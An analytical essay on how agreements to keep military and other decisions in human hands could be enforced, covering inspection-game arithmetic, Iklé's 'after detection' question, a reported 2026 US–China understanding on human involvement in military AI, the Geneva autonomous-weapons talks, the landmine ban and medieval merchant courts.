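# Verification without enforcement in agreements to restrain delegation to AI

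## What a detected breach costs the cheater

In an agreement to restrain delegation to AI, rival states or companies promise to keep certain decisions in human hands or to limit the AI systems that would take those decisions over. Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people used to make, with little or no human approval. Diplomats have discussed such promises for weapons, and researchers have drafted treaties that would restrict the most capable AI systems. Much of the writing on these agreements concerns how the parties could check on one another, using satellites, inspectors or, one day, an honest AI system that reports what it finds. What happens to a party caught cheating is a separate problem that is much older than AI.

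Suppose two rival states, Northland and Southland, agree that an officer must approve every shot at an aircraft that an AI system has classed as hostile. Two years later, a report that both governments accept as true shows that Southland's air-defence batteries now fire without human approval. Southland reacts faster than Northland and needs fewer trained officers. Whether Southland loses anything from the breach depends on how Northland or others respond.

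### Why rivals hand decisions over

Competition gives each side a reason to delegate even when both would prefer that neither did. A person who must approve each step limits the speed of the whole process. If people do all of a hundred-hour job, automating ten of those hours saves a tenth of the time. Once people do only twenty hours and machines do the rest almost instantly, automating another ten hours doubles the speed. A side therefore gains the most speed by removing its last human approvals.

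*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes this pressure inside the firms that build the most advanced AI. According to Anthropic figures cited in the paper, sessions with the company's Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, and the share of research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. Senior staff still make go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model, though Pistillo and colleagues think companies may soon begin to hand those over too.

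Economists and strategists often describe such a situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents, and disputes, the version that advocates of an AI race have in mind. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the same ranking fits Northland and Southland well enough if "races" is replaced with "lets its AI fire without approval".

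### Verification and enforcement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. A breach is any conduct the agreement forbids, and cheating is a breach that is deliberate and hidden. Enforcement is anything that makes a party worse off for committing a breach, whoever imposes it.

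In writing on AI, "enforcement" can mean stopping a breach as well as punishing one, which can mislead. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposed AI agreements. Many of the measures it discusses under verification and enforcement, such as cutting the power to a monitored data centre, physically stop a breach. It leaves out the part of an agreement that penalises violations. Cutting the power works on machines that the parties already control, but it has no effect on Southland, whose batteries are on its own soil and under its own command.

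This section makes the generous assumption that detection is truthful, meaning that the finding of breach is true and the parties believe it. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, that better monitoring also exposes more of a state's secrets, which makes states less willing to allow it. But the assumption isolates the question of what a cheater loses, because once the facts are settled, any remaining failure must come from the response.

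### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised the same question more than sixty years ago, when governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests and debating mostly how to detect a secret one. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the research institute RAND, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless he fears consequences that outweigh his gains. He repeated the argument in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article that Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. "What counts are the political and military consequences of a violation," Iklé wrote, and a state will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

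He considered four kinds of consequence. He thought world opinion was the weakest, because the public forgets. The second was the political reaction of the injured country, including sanctions. He thought such measures would affect a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and he expected the injured country to tire of them because it would not want to put its other long-term policies at risk.

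The other two kinds were military. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have held with no agreement. For Northland, that means letting its own batteries fire without approval. Iklé saw little deterrence in this, because a cheater gains an advantage if nobody notices and only returns to an even position if somebody does: "heads you lose, tails we're even." With punitive measures, the injured country also treats the breach as evidence of hostile intent, gives up restraint more widely and spends more on arms, so the cheater risks ending up worse off than if it had kept its word. Iklé thought this was the better deterrent, but that it involved a "double sacrifice" of heavier military spending and the danger of a faster arms race.

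Iklé was pessimistic about the whole programme. Forty years later, Roberts found many more tools for responding to breaches than Iklé had foreseen, including standing treaty bodies and a United Nations Security Council that could act as a court of last resort. But he found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without the cheating government falling. His main examples were Iraq and North Korea as of 2001, so his evidence is old.

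### When complying pays

Let C be the value to Southland of complying, T the value of cheating when nobody answers, R the value of cheating when somebody does, and p the chance of detection. For the moment, suppose that detection always brings the answer. A cheater then expects p × R + (1 − p) × T. Complying is at least as good when C is no smaller than that, which rearranges to:

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

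Let T = 10, C = 6 and R = 2. The temptation to cheat, T − C, is 4, and the loss if the other side responds, T − R, is 8, so p must be at least 0.5. Southland gains nothing by cheating if it thinks it has an even chance of being caught. If the response is weaker, so that R = 7, the formula gives 4/3, which is higher than any probability can be. Southland would then prefer to cheat even if it were certain of being caught, because 7 is more than 6.

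| Value of cheating when answered (R) | Detection needed, with T = 10 and C = 6 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 6 | 100% |
| 7 | no level is enough |

The condition comes from the theory of inspection games. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives it for treaties such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, setting the value of compliance at zero, and for ticket checks on public transport. On average, a passenger gains nothing by dodging the fare once the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. If the fare is 3 euros, inspectors need to check one passenger in twenty when the fine is 60 euros, and every passenger when the fine is 3 euros.

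The condition can be rewritten as p × (T − R) ≥ T − C, where the chance of detection, p, is multiplied by the punishment, T − R. Within limits, more of one makes up for less of the other, as the transport company's stiff fine makes up for a low chance of detection. But if either is zero, the product is zero, however large the other is. If no punishment follows detection, even perfect monitoring leaves Southland as tempted to cheat as before.

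Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, reached nearly the same inequality at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. They remark that a perfect detector would virtually ensure deterrence. That is true in their model because they assume that the cheater ranks being challenged below complying (R < C), and whether that assumption holds is the hard part of the problem.

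Their version also allows for false alarms, which lower the value of complying because an honest state may still face the response to a breach. If a false accusation is worth 0 to Southland and happens one time in ten, complying is worth 5.4 instead of 6, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 50% to 57.5%. This problem does not arise if detection never accuses an honest state.

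Detecting a breach does not guarantee a response. Lippitz and Strait count a detection only if a response follows, reasoning that evidence that leads to nothing is of little concern to the evader. Their single probability therefore combines the chance of detection with the chance that anyone acts on it. If Southland is 90% sure that Northland will find out and 50% sure that Northland will then do something, the combined probability is 45%, below the 50% needed in the first example. Iklé describes three ways a cheater can escape a penalty. Discouraging a reaction lowers the chance of a response, while circumventing or absorbing the reaction raises R. The response must also come within the response window, while it can still deny the cheater its gain.

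By this calculation, restorative measures deter better than Iklé's phrase suggests if the agreement was worth a good deal to the cheater, because the cheater loses its rival's restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma above, T is 4, C is 3, and a return to mutual racing leaves R at 2, so a detection chance of one half is enough. If the agreement gave Southland almost nothing over open competition, R is close to C, and restoring the old situation deters only when detection is almost certain.

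*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligent AI endangers everyone, including the winner, so rational states would want to comply as long as they trusted the others to do so. In the notation above, T is then below C and the threshold falls below zero, so deterrence would be unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go part of the way, revising their table so that racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. Chayes (2021), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, says verification both deters would-be violators and reassures those who comply, and on this view the reassurance would still be needed.

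The argument may well be right about superintelligence, if governments come to share the belief behind it, but it is much weaker for most of the decisions that an agreement on delegation would cover. Southland keeps all the benefit of faster air-defence batteries, while the added danger of a mistaken shot is small on any given day and falls largely on other people's aircraft. Southland therefore gains more by cheating than by complying (T is above C), so someone has to penalize cheating to deter it.

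### Four sources of cost

When detection is certain, p equals 1 and the condition reduces to R < C. Four mechanisms can bring R below C.

A state can respond in kind to a breach by dropping its own restraint. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on computer chips with built-in controls, describes an agreement that would rest mainly on this threat. States would understand that if they broke the rules, the others would probably stop verifying and complying too, leaving everyone in more danger. A state can respond this way quickly and without anyone's permission, but doing so also harms the state itself, and some states will not do it at all. The United States gave up its biological arsenal in 1969 and, as Roberts notes, was not going to rebuild it just because Russia had kept one.

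Sanctions are economic or political penalties on a state or firm for its conduct. The usual model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency reports violations of the treaty and the Security Council has the authority to respond. The paper also suggests trade restrictions on anyone who breaks agreed limits on computing power. Sanctions let Northland respond without copying the conduct it objects to. But they depend on other states joining and continuing to take part, and those states may not feel threatened. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's.

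Market access is permission to sell to or buy from a group of countries, which the group grants or withholds according to conduct. Unlike with an ordinary sanction, the condition is written into the rules beforehand, so nobody has to assemble a coalition after the breach. Daley lists suspending reciprocal market access among the graduated consequences that an AI agreement should contain from the start. A third party, someone the breach has not harmed, can take part by refusing to deal with the cheater. If Southland's electronics firms would lose sales worth 5 on the scale used above, a weak response leaves Southland with 2 instead of 7, and an even chance of detection is again enough to deter it.

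Domestic law makes the cheater answer to its own courts and regulators. In the agreement between the United States and China that Daley imagines, national law would oblige laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A company that broke its government's promise would face a domestic penalty. Domestic law is usually the weakest of the four against a government that breaks its own promise. A Southland commander might face a court martial for removing the approval step against orders, but would have no domestic penalty to fear if ordered to remove it.

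### Those who never signed

A holdout is a state or firm that stays outside an agreement and can gain from the restraint of those inside. Suppose that Westland, a neighbour of both states, never signed. It can let its batteries fire without approval and face no agreed penalty, because it has broken no promise. This also weakens the agreement between the others. If Westland's advantage cuts the value of complying from 6 to 4, and T and R stay the same, the chance of detection needed to deter Southland from cheating rises from 50% to 75%.

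Agreements have tried to deal with this by restricting trade with states that stay out. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its members from selling certain industrially useful chemicals to states that have not joined. Of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips, and one would also restrict non-parties' access to cloud computing. Such measures would most affect outsiders that cannot make their own chips.

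### Questions for each case

A common list of questions makes it possible to compare very different agreements. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* did this for four arms-control cases, from the Treaty of Versailles to North Korea. The Institute's list runs to at least a dozen questions, covering among other things which responses states considered, whether inducements helped and whether one side cared more than the other. For agreements on delegation, five will do:

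- Who knew of the breach? If only one intelligence service knows, no third party can act on it.
- Could anyone prove it in public? Iklé wanted evidence that would impress the public as "authoritative and impartial". In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and failed to persuade many of its own allies. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to sign up for punishment.
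- Who imposed a cost, and through which of the four mechanisms?
- Did the cheater stop? A penalty can be painful and still leave the breach in place, in which case its only possible use is as a warning to others.
- Who stayed outside, and what did they gain by it?

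## Human control of weapons in US–China and Geneva diplomacy

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says the United States and China have agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to this when they met in Shenzhen the day before. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that "SI" (short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI) "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He added that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

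Neither government has published a text of the agreement. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported the following week that no written statement after the talks included it. China's foreign ministry wrote only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control. The ministry did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

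Bessent's wording also changed within a single interview. At one point he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a single shot from Southland's air-defence batteries. The phrase about major operations probably would not cover that shot. It would also allow an AI system to choose and strike several thousand targets in a day, provided a general had ordered the air campaign. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only approve the whole operation, and noted that the US administration had not explained this.

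### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in Lima in November 2024, affirming that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the statement and the Chinese government's summary of the meeting repeated it, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the Shenzhen meeting, describes the 2024 statement as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

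The 2024 statement also has no inspections or penalties behind it, but a violation would be much harder to dispute. It concerns one decision, which very few people can make, and both governments endorsed it. A machine that could order a nuclear launch by itself would break the promise on any reading. The statement does not settle how far a president may rely on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles, so some room for dispute remains. Still, nobody could deny that a nuclear launch was "major". Bessent's version covers far more military activity and is vaguer.

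### The dialogue and the incident channel

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are a few sentences each and differ mainly in whether they use "SI" or "AI". Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round of talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

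The channel was not yet operating when the presidents met in Shenzhen. In a speech before that trip, Bessent still listed it among the things the talks were meant to establish (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Berkowitz (2026) had pointed out in September that nobody knew which incidents would justify using it (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

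In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would still have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff for the job. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

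Most of these examples are accidents. A working channel would let a government explain that one of its systems had malfunctioned before the other government mistook the event for an attack, which could matter a great deal in a crisis. It would help much less against cheating, because a government that has deliberately removed human approval has no reason to report it. That government could even use the channel as cover. If Southland's batteries shot down an aircraft with no officer involved, Southland could send an alert blaming a software fault.

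Earlier channels between the two countries have also proved fragile. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two sides agreed to restore it, but they have used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A first dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of US administration, according to the Asia Society. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes that meeting as mismatched, with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

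Military contacts increased in November 2026, with meetings in Washington on crisis communication and in Shanghai on unsafe encounters at sea. But a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly because US administration officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### A breach that the cheater can admit

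Suppose both governments accept as true a report that one of them has just run a week of drone strikes in which an AI system chose every target. This is a large assumption, because a satellite can detect a missile launch but not whether an officer approved it first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

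The accused government could accept every line of the report and still deny a breach. It could say that the strikes did not amount to a major operation, or that a human was involved because a general approved the whole campaign. China's government, if accused, could add that it never published any promise about military operations. Truthful detection would establish what happened, but the parties would still disagree about what they had promised. The previous section described governments that preferred arguing about evidence to joining in a punishment. The vagueness of the Shenzhen understanding would give them something to argue about even if the evidence were perfect.

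Even if the accuser won that argument, it would have no agreed penalty to impose. It could drop its own restraint in response, but it is not clear that either side has given anything up. On 30 September 2026, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's AI and drone capabilities (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). If automating never stopped, a threat to resume it would do little to deter cheating. In the notation of the previous section, the value of cheating when answered (R) would be almost the same as the value of cheating when nobody answers (T), so no chance of detection would be high enough.

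Economic means of enforcing the understanding look no better. The two governments can hurt each other's trade, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* cites analysts who say Beijing is prepared to answer further American restrictions in kind. But those measures are part of a wider rivalry. The US government tightened its chip export controls three days before the meeting, and Bessent said the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". If China faces a restriction whether or not it keeps its officers in the loop, the restriction gives it no reason to do so. The US government could offer to relax the restriction in exchange for compliance, though Bessent kept the two subjects apart.

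Domestic law might eventually bind the American side. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability, judgment and skill in the US military as it adopts AI. Congress had passed neither when Frudd wrote in November. A US law also would not increase the consequences China would face for a breach.

### Why the promise might hold anyway

A defender of the understanding could reply that it needs no penalty because neither side wants to break it. An AI system that mistakes a flock of birds for an attack and starts a war harms the country that owns it. Political leaders also like to command their own armed forces, and they lose some of that command if software can start a battle without their approval. Xi said at the White House in September that AI development should always be "under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication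 channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and Bessent included keeping human judgment in control among his aims for the dialogue. If they mean it, each side gains more by complying than by cheating.

This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. A country whose submarines would survive a surprise attack gains little from launching a few minutes sooner, and acting on a false alarm could lead to its destruction. In the 2024 statement, both governments may therefore have promised only what they would have done anyway.

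Even in this favourable case, each side has to believe that the other is keeping the promise too. Suppose that complying is worth 6 to Southland and secretly automating is worth only 5, as long as Northland keeps its officers in place. Southland is not tempted. But if Northland has secretly automated, Southland gets 0 by waiting for human approval and 2 by automating as well. Let q be the chance, in Southland's eyes, that Northland is complying. Southland does better to comply when

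6q > 5q + 2(1 − q)

which means that q must be above two thirds. Verification could give Southland that confidence without anyone being punished. The Shenzhen understanding provides no verification, so each government has to rely on its own intelligence and on what it thinks the other wants.

A public promise could still make it harder for an officer to propose removing the approval step, and it gives negotiators a starting point for more precise text. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that talks could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure. He also thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

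The argument from self-interest fails where speed decides who wins. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its adversaries can. Suppose thirty drones reach a Southland battery within one minute, and an officer needs twenty seconds to judge each one. Judging them all would take ten minutes. To clear all thirty within the minute, she would have two seconds for each and could do little more than press the button. Southland could still record a human approval for every shot and truthfully say that a person was involved.

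Liao warned that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Human control could disappear this way without anyone deciding to cheat, even while the formal approval step stays in place. Heads of government will probably go on deciding whether to start a war, because they have good reasons not to delegate that decision and usually have time to make it, so the understanding seems likely to hold there. Bessent's wording is least clear about decisions made once the fighting starts, when the temptation to delegate is greatest.

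### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The Shenzhen understanding does not include any other country that builds autonomous weapons. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a meeting on the same trip, but The Korea Times does not list AI among the subjects of their joint statement. Diplomats have tried to reach a wider group of states through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. It has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers, and many governments want to add one on autonomous weapons.

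In these talks, an autonomous weapon is one that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. This definition is more useful than "a human involved" because it depends on whether people make the two most important decisions, choosing the target and deciding to attack it. Under this definition, the air campaign whose targets an AI system chose would count as autonomous even though a general had ordered it.

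The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on Saturday 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press. In the same week that Bessent announced a promise to keep humans involved in major military operations, American diplomats were resisting a binding rule on a closely related subject.

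The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Negotiations had also been blocked at the previous review conference in December 2021, mainly by Russia, the United States, India and Israel, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries in favour of new law then. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). That growth in support did not overcome the veto. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority", according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

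The delegates settled on a weaker mandate. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, since the experts now have a mandate to write a text, but states have not committed to making it binding.

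The consensus rule is meant to keep the main military powers inside the agreement, but it also gives them a veto over anything that would restrain them. Supporters of a ban could avoid that veto by writing a separate treaty, as Human Rights Watch suggested in 2021, or by moving the talks to the UN General Assembly. They would probably get a clearer rule, but many of the countries with the most advanced weapons would not sign.

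### What the landmine ban did to members and outsiders

Campaigners against antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them, faced the same choice in the 1990s. Talks under the 1980 convention tightened restrictions in 1996 but did not ban the mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a separate treaty banning them, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

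Russia's neighbours tolerated its absence from the Mine Ban Treaty for some time, and Finland and Poland both joined in 2012 even though Russia had not. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines there on an enormous scale. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. In a joint statement, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend their territory. Finland's government also cited the threat from Russia.

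Ukraine could not leave so easily, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. In mid-2025 its government announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several other members objected.

Detection and punishment played no part in any of this. Russia had not joined the mine ban, so it could not breach it. The five departing countries did not need to cheat, because a member at peace can leave lawfully with six months' notice. In the earlier example, Westland's freedom to automate cut the value of complying for Southland from 6 to 4. If Westland became so threatening that complying was worth 1 and leaving was worth 2, Southland would give notice, and a severe penalty for cheating would not stop it. Most agreements between states let members leave, so a holdout can damage an agreement even when every member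 obeys it.

The great majority of members have stayed in the treaty so far, and Norway, which also borders Russia, said in 2025 that it would stay. The five governments left once they feared that the holdout would attack them. Its existence alone was evidently not enough to drive members away.

The treaty's members also influenced countries outside it. Campaigners who monitor the treaty count Egypt, Israel and Nepal among the countries that stopped making antipersonnel mines without joining. The United States has not used them on any large scale since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 the Obama administration decided not to use them outside the Korean peninsula. The treaty does not fully explain this restraint, since the United States had already stopped exporting these mines in 1992, five years before the ban. Later administrations loosened the 2014 policy and then tightened it again, and in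 November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty.

The ban on antipersonnel mines could affect outsiders partly because members promise not to help anyone do what it forbids. British or Canadian troops could not help an American commander lay mines during a joint operation. Members impose no general trade penalty on countries that stay out, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did. The pressure therefore falls mainly on outsiders that fight alongside members, and it did not stop Russia from laying mines in Ukraine. It works best on outsiders that do not badly need the weapon.

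A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have the same uneven effect, and it would be harder to apply. Anyone can photograph a mine in a field, but examining a drone recovered from a battlefield may not reveal whether a person chose its target. Speed also matters more to a modern army than antipersonnel mines did to the United States after 1991, so states outside the treaty would give up more by following it. Belgium, a NATO member and one of the seven countries behind the Geneva proposal, could refuse to join American operations that relied on forbidden weapons, but Russia has no ally among the seven that could do the same.

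## Merchant courts and financial blacklists that work through third parties

Third parties can deter a cheater without being its military allies, provided that each has a selfish reason to avoid dealing with cheats. Economists have used medieval trade fairs to work out when traders have such a reason. Today, many banks show much the same caution toward countries on a published list of those with weak controls on dirty money.

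### A judge who could only keep a list

The fairs of Champagne, in north-eastern France, were the centre of European long-distance trade for much of the thirteenth century. Merchants there often dealt with strangers, showing samples and promising to deliver or pay later, so a cheat could leave before his victim noticed. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how a court could help if it could not seize the goods of a merchant who had left.

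They treat each deal as a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1 and leaves the partner with a loss, and if both cheat, which amounts to no deal, both get 0. No two traders ever meet twice. If nobody knows how a stranger has behaved before, everybody cheats. The economists then add a judge, and each round runs like this:

1. Before dealing, each trader may pay the judge to say whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
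2. The two deal honestly, cheat or refuse to deal.
3. A victim may complain to the judge at his own expense, but only if he paid for the inquiry in step 1.
4. The judge, who in the basic model always finds the truth, awards damages against a cheater.
5. The cheater decides whether to pay.
6. If he does not, the judge puts the unpaid judgment on permanent record.

Traders refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. A cheater who ignores the judge therefore loses all his future business, while one who pays can carry on trading. The threat works if

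value of future trade ≥ cost of paying the judgment ≥ extra gain from cheating

The award must also cover the victim's cost of complaining, or the judge will never hear about the breach.

In the most demanding of the paper's numerical examples, cheating brings in 7, an inquiry costs a third of a unit, a complaint costs 3, and half of whatever the cheater hands over is lost in the transfer. A judgment that costs the cheater 6 gives the victim 3, just enough to make complaining worthwhile, and cancels the cheater's extra gain of 6. Whether he pays depends on the value of his future trade. After the inquiry fee, each future deal is worth two thirds of a unit to him. If he values each round's profit at 90% of the previous round's, all his future deals together are worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 6, so he has just enough reason to pay. At 80%, they are worth only about 2.7, and he will keep the money and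 never come back.

### Why traders would pay to ask, and why the judge would stay honest

Checking a stranger's record benefits other traders because these checks deter cheating, but each trader would rather leave the checking to others. The rule in step 3 gives him a reason to do it himself. A trader who has not asked about his partner's record cannot bring a complaint, and the partner, knowing this, has no reason to treat him honestly.

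Self-interest is enough reason for a merchant to refuse to deal with a known cheater. Someone with an unpaid judgment against him has already lost his future business, so he has nothing more to lose by cheating again.

The judge lives on the fees, but he could try to earn more by threatening to record a false judgment against an honest trader who refuses to bribe him. Milgrom and colleagues show that this threat can fail if traders expect a judge who gets one bribe to keep demanding more. The trader then refuses to pay and stays away for that round, so the judge loses a fee and gains nothing.

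For this to work, the temptation to cheat must be somewhat smaller than the rest of the system requires. With the numbers above, a trader could pay a tiny bribe, cheat his partner and leave for good with almost 6.7, which is more than the 6 that his future trade is worth. He would refuse if he valued the next round at 91% instead of 90%. The economists leave open what they think is the hardest problem, which is that a cheater could bribe the judge to hide an unpaid judgment. That problem does not arise if detection is assumed to be truthful.

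### The courts that Champagne really had

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found no private judges at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts and appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Towns and the church also ran courts, and foreign merchants chose to use them. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, goes further and treats the wider story that merchants made their own legal code as a myth. The 1990 model is therefore better read as an account of what a truthful record could do than as evidence that one did so at Champagne.

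After about 1260, the wardens did use exclusion against debtors who had left. They wrote to the authorities where the debtor was staying, and after at least three letters they could threaten to ban all merchants under those authorities from the fairs. In 1299–1300 they threatened London's merchants because the lord mayor had decided that a Florentine in the city did not owe a disputed debt. Such threats often failed. The Florentine authorities once replied that they were too busy to deal with a debt, and the bishop of Paris paid a modest sum to have a ban on his subjects cancelled.

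Edwards and Ogilvie still include lost trade in their explanation. Before 1260, a debtor who fled could escape the courts only by staying away permanently, and the fairs offered business he could not find elsewhere. The prospect of losing that business probably kept many merchants honest, but officials could also arrest a debtor who came back.

The fairs also depended on the ruler who hosted them. The counts earned a good income from them and treated foreigners fairly. The French crown took over in 1285, and in January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, its officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one fair and sold their goods. Tax income from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. The merchants could punish the king only by taking their trade elsewhere.

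### Letters about dishonest agents

Better evidence for punishment by reputation comes from the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could steal them or lie about the price. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) used letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue to argue that the merchants formed a "coalition" whose members shared news about agents, so an agent who cheated one of them could expect to lose work from the others.

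Greif's explanation for why uninvolved merchants would join in resembles the one for the fairs. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose by cheating, so hiring him is riskier even if he is no more dishonest than other agents. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling an elder's money, complained in one letter that his correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote in another that nobody would go into business with him.

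Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, replied that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition existed, and that the Maghribis also used courts to enforce agreements with agents. Greif (2012) reexamined the five disputed cases in *The Maghribi traders*. The "court" where someone had heard the story about Abūn was a *majlis*, which can be any room where people gather, and Greif found no sign of a court of law. In another case, a merchant in Egypt had appealed to a court several times but failed to get his money from an agent in Tunisia. Other traders then withheld money they owed the agent.

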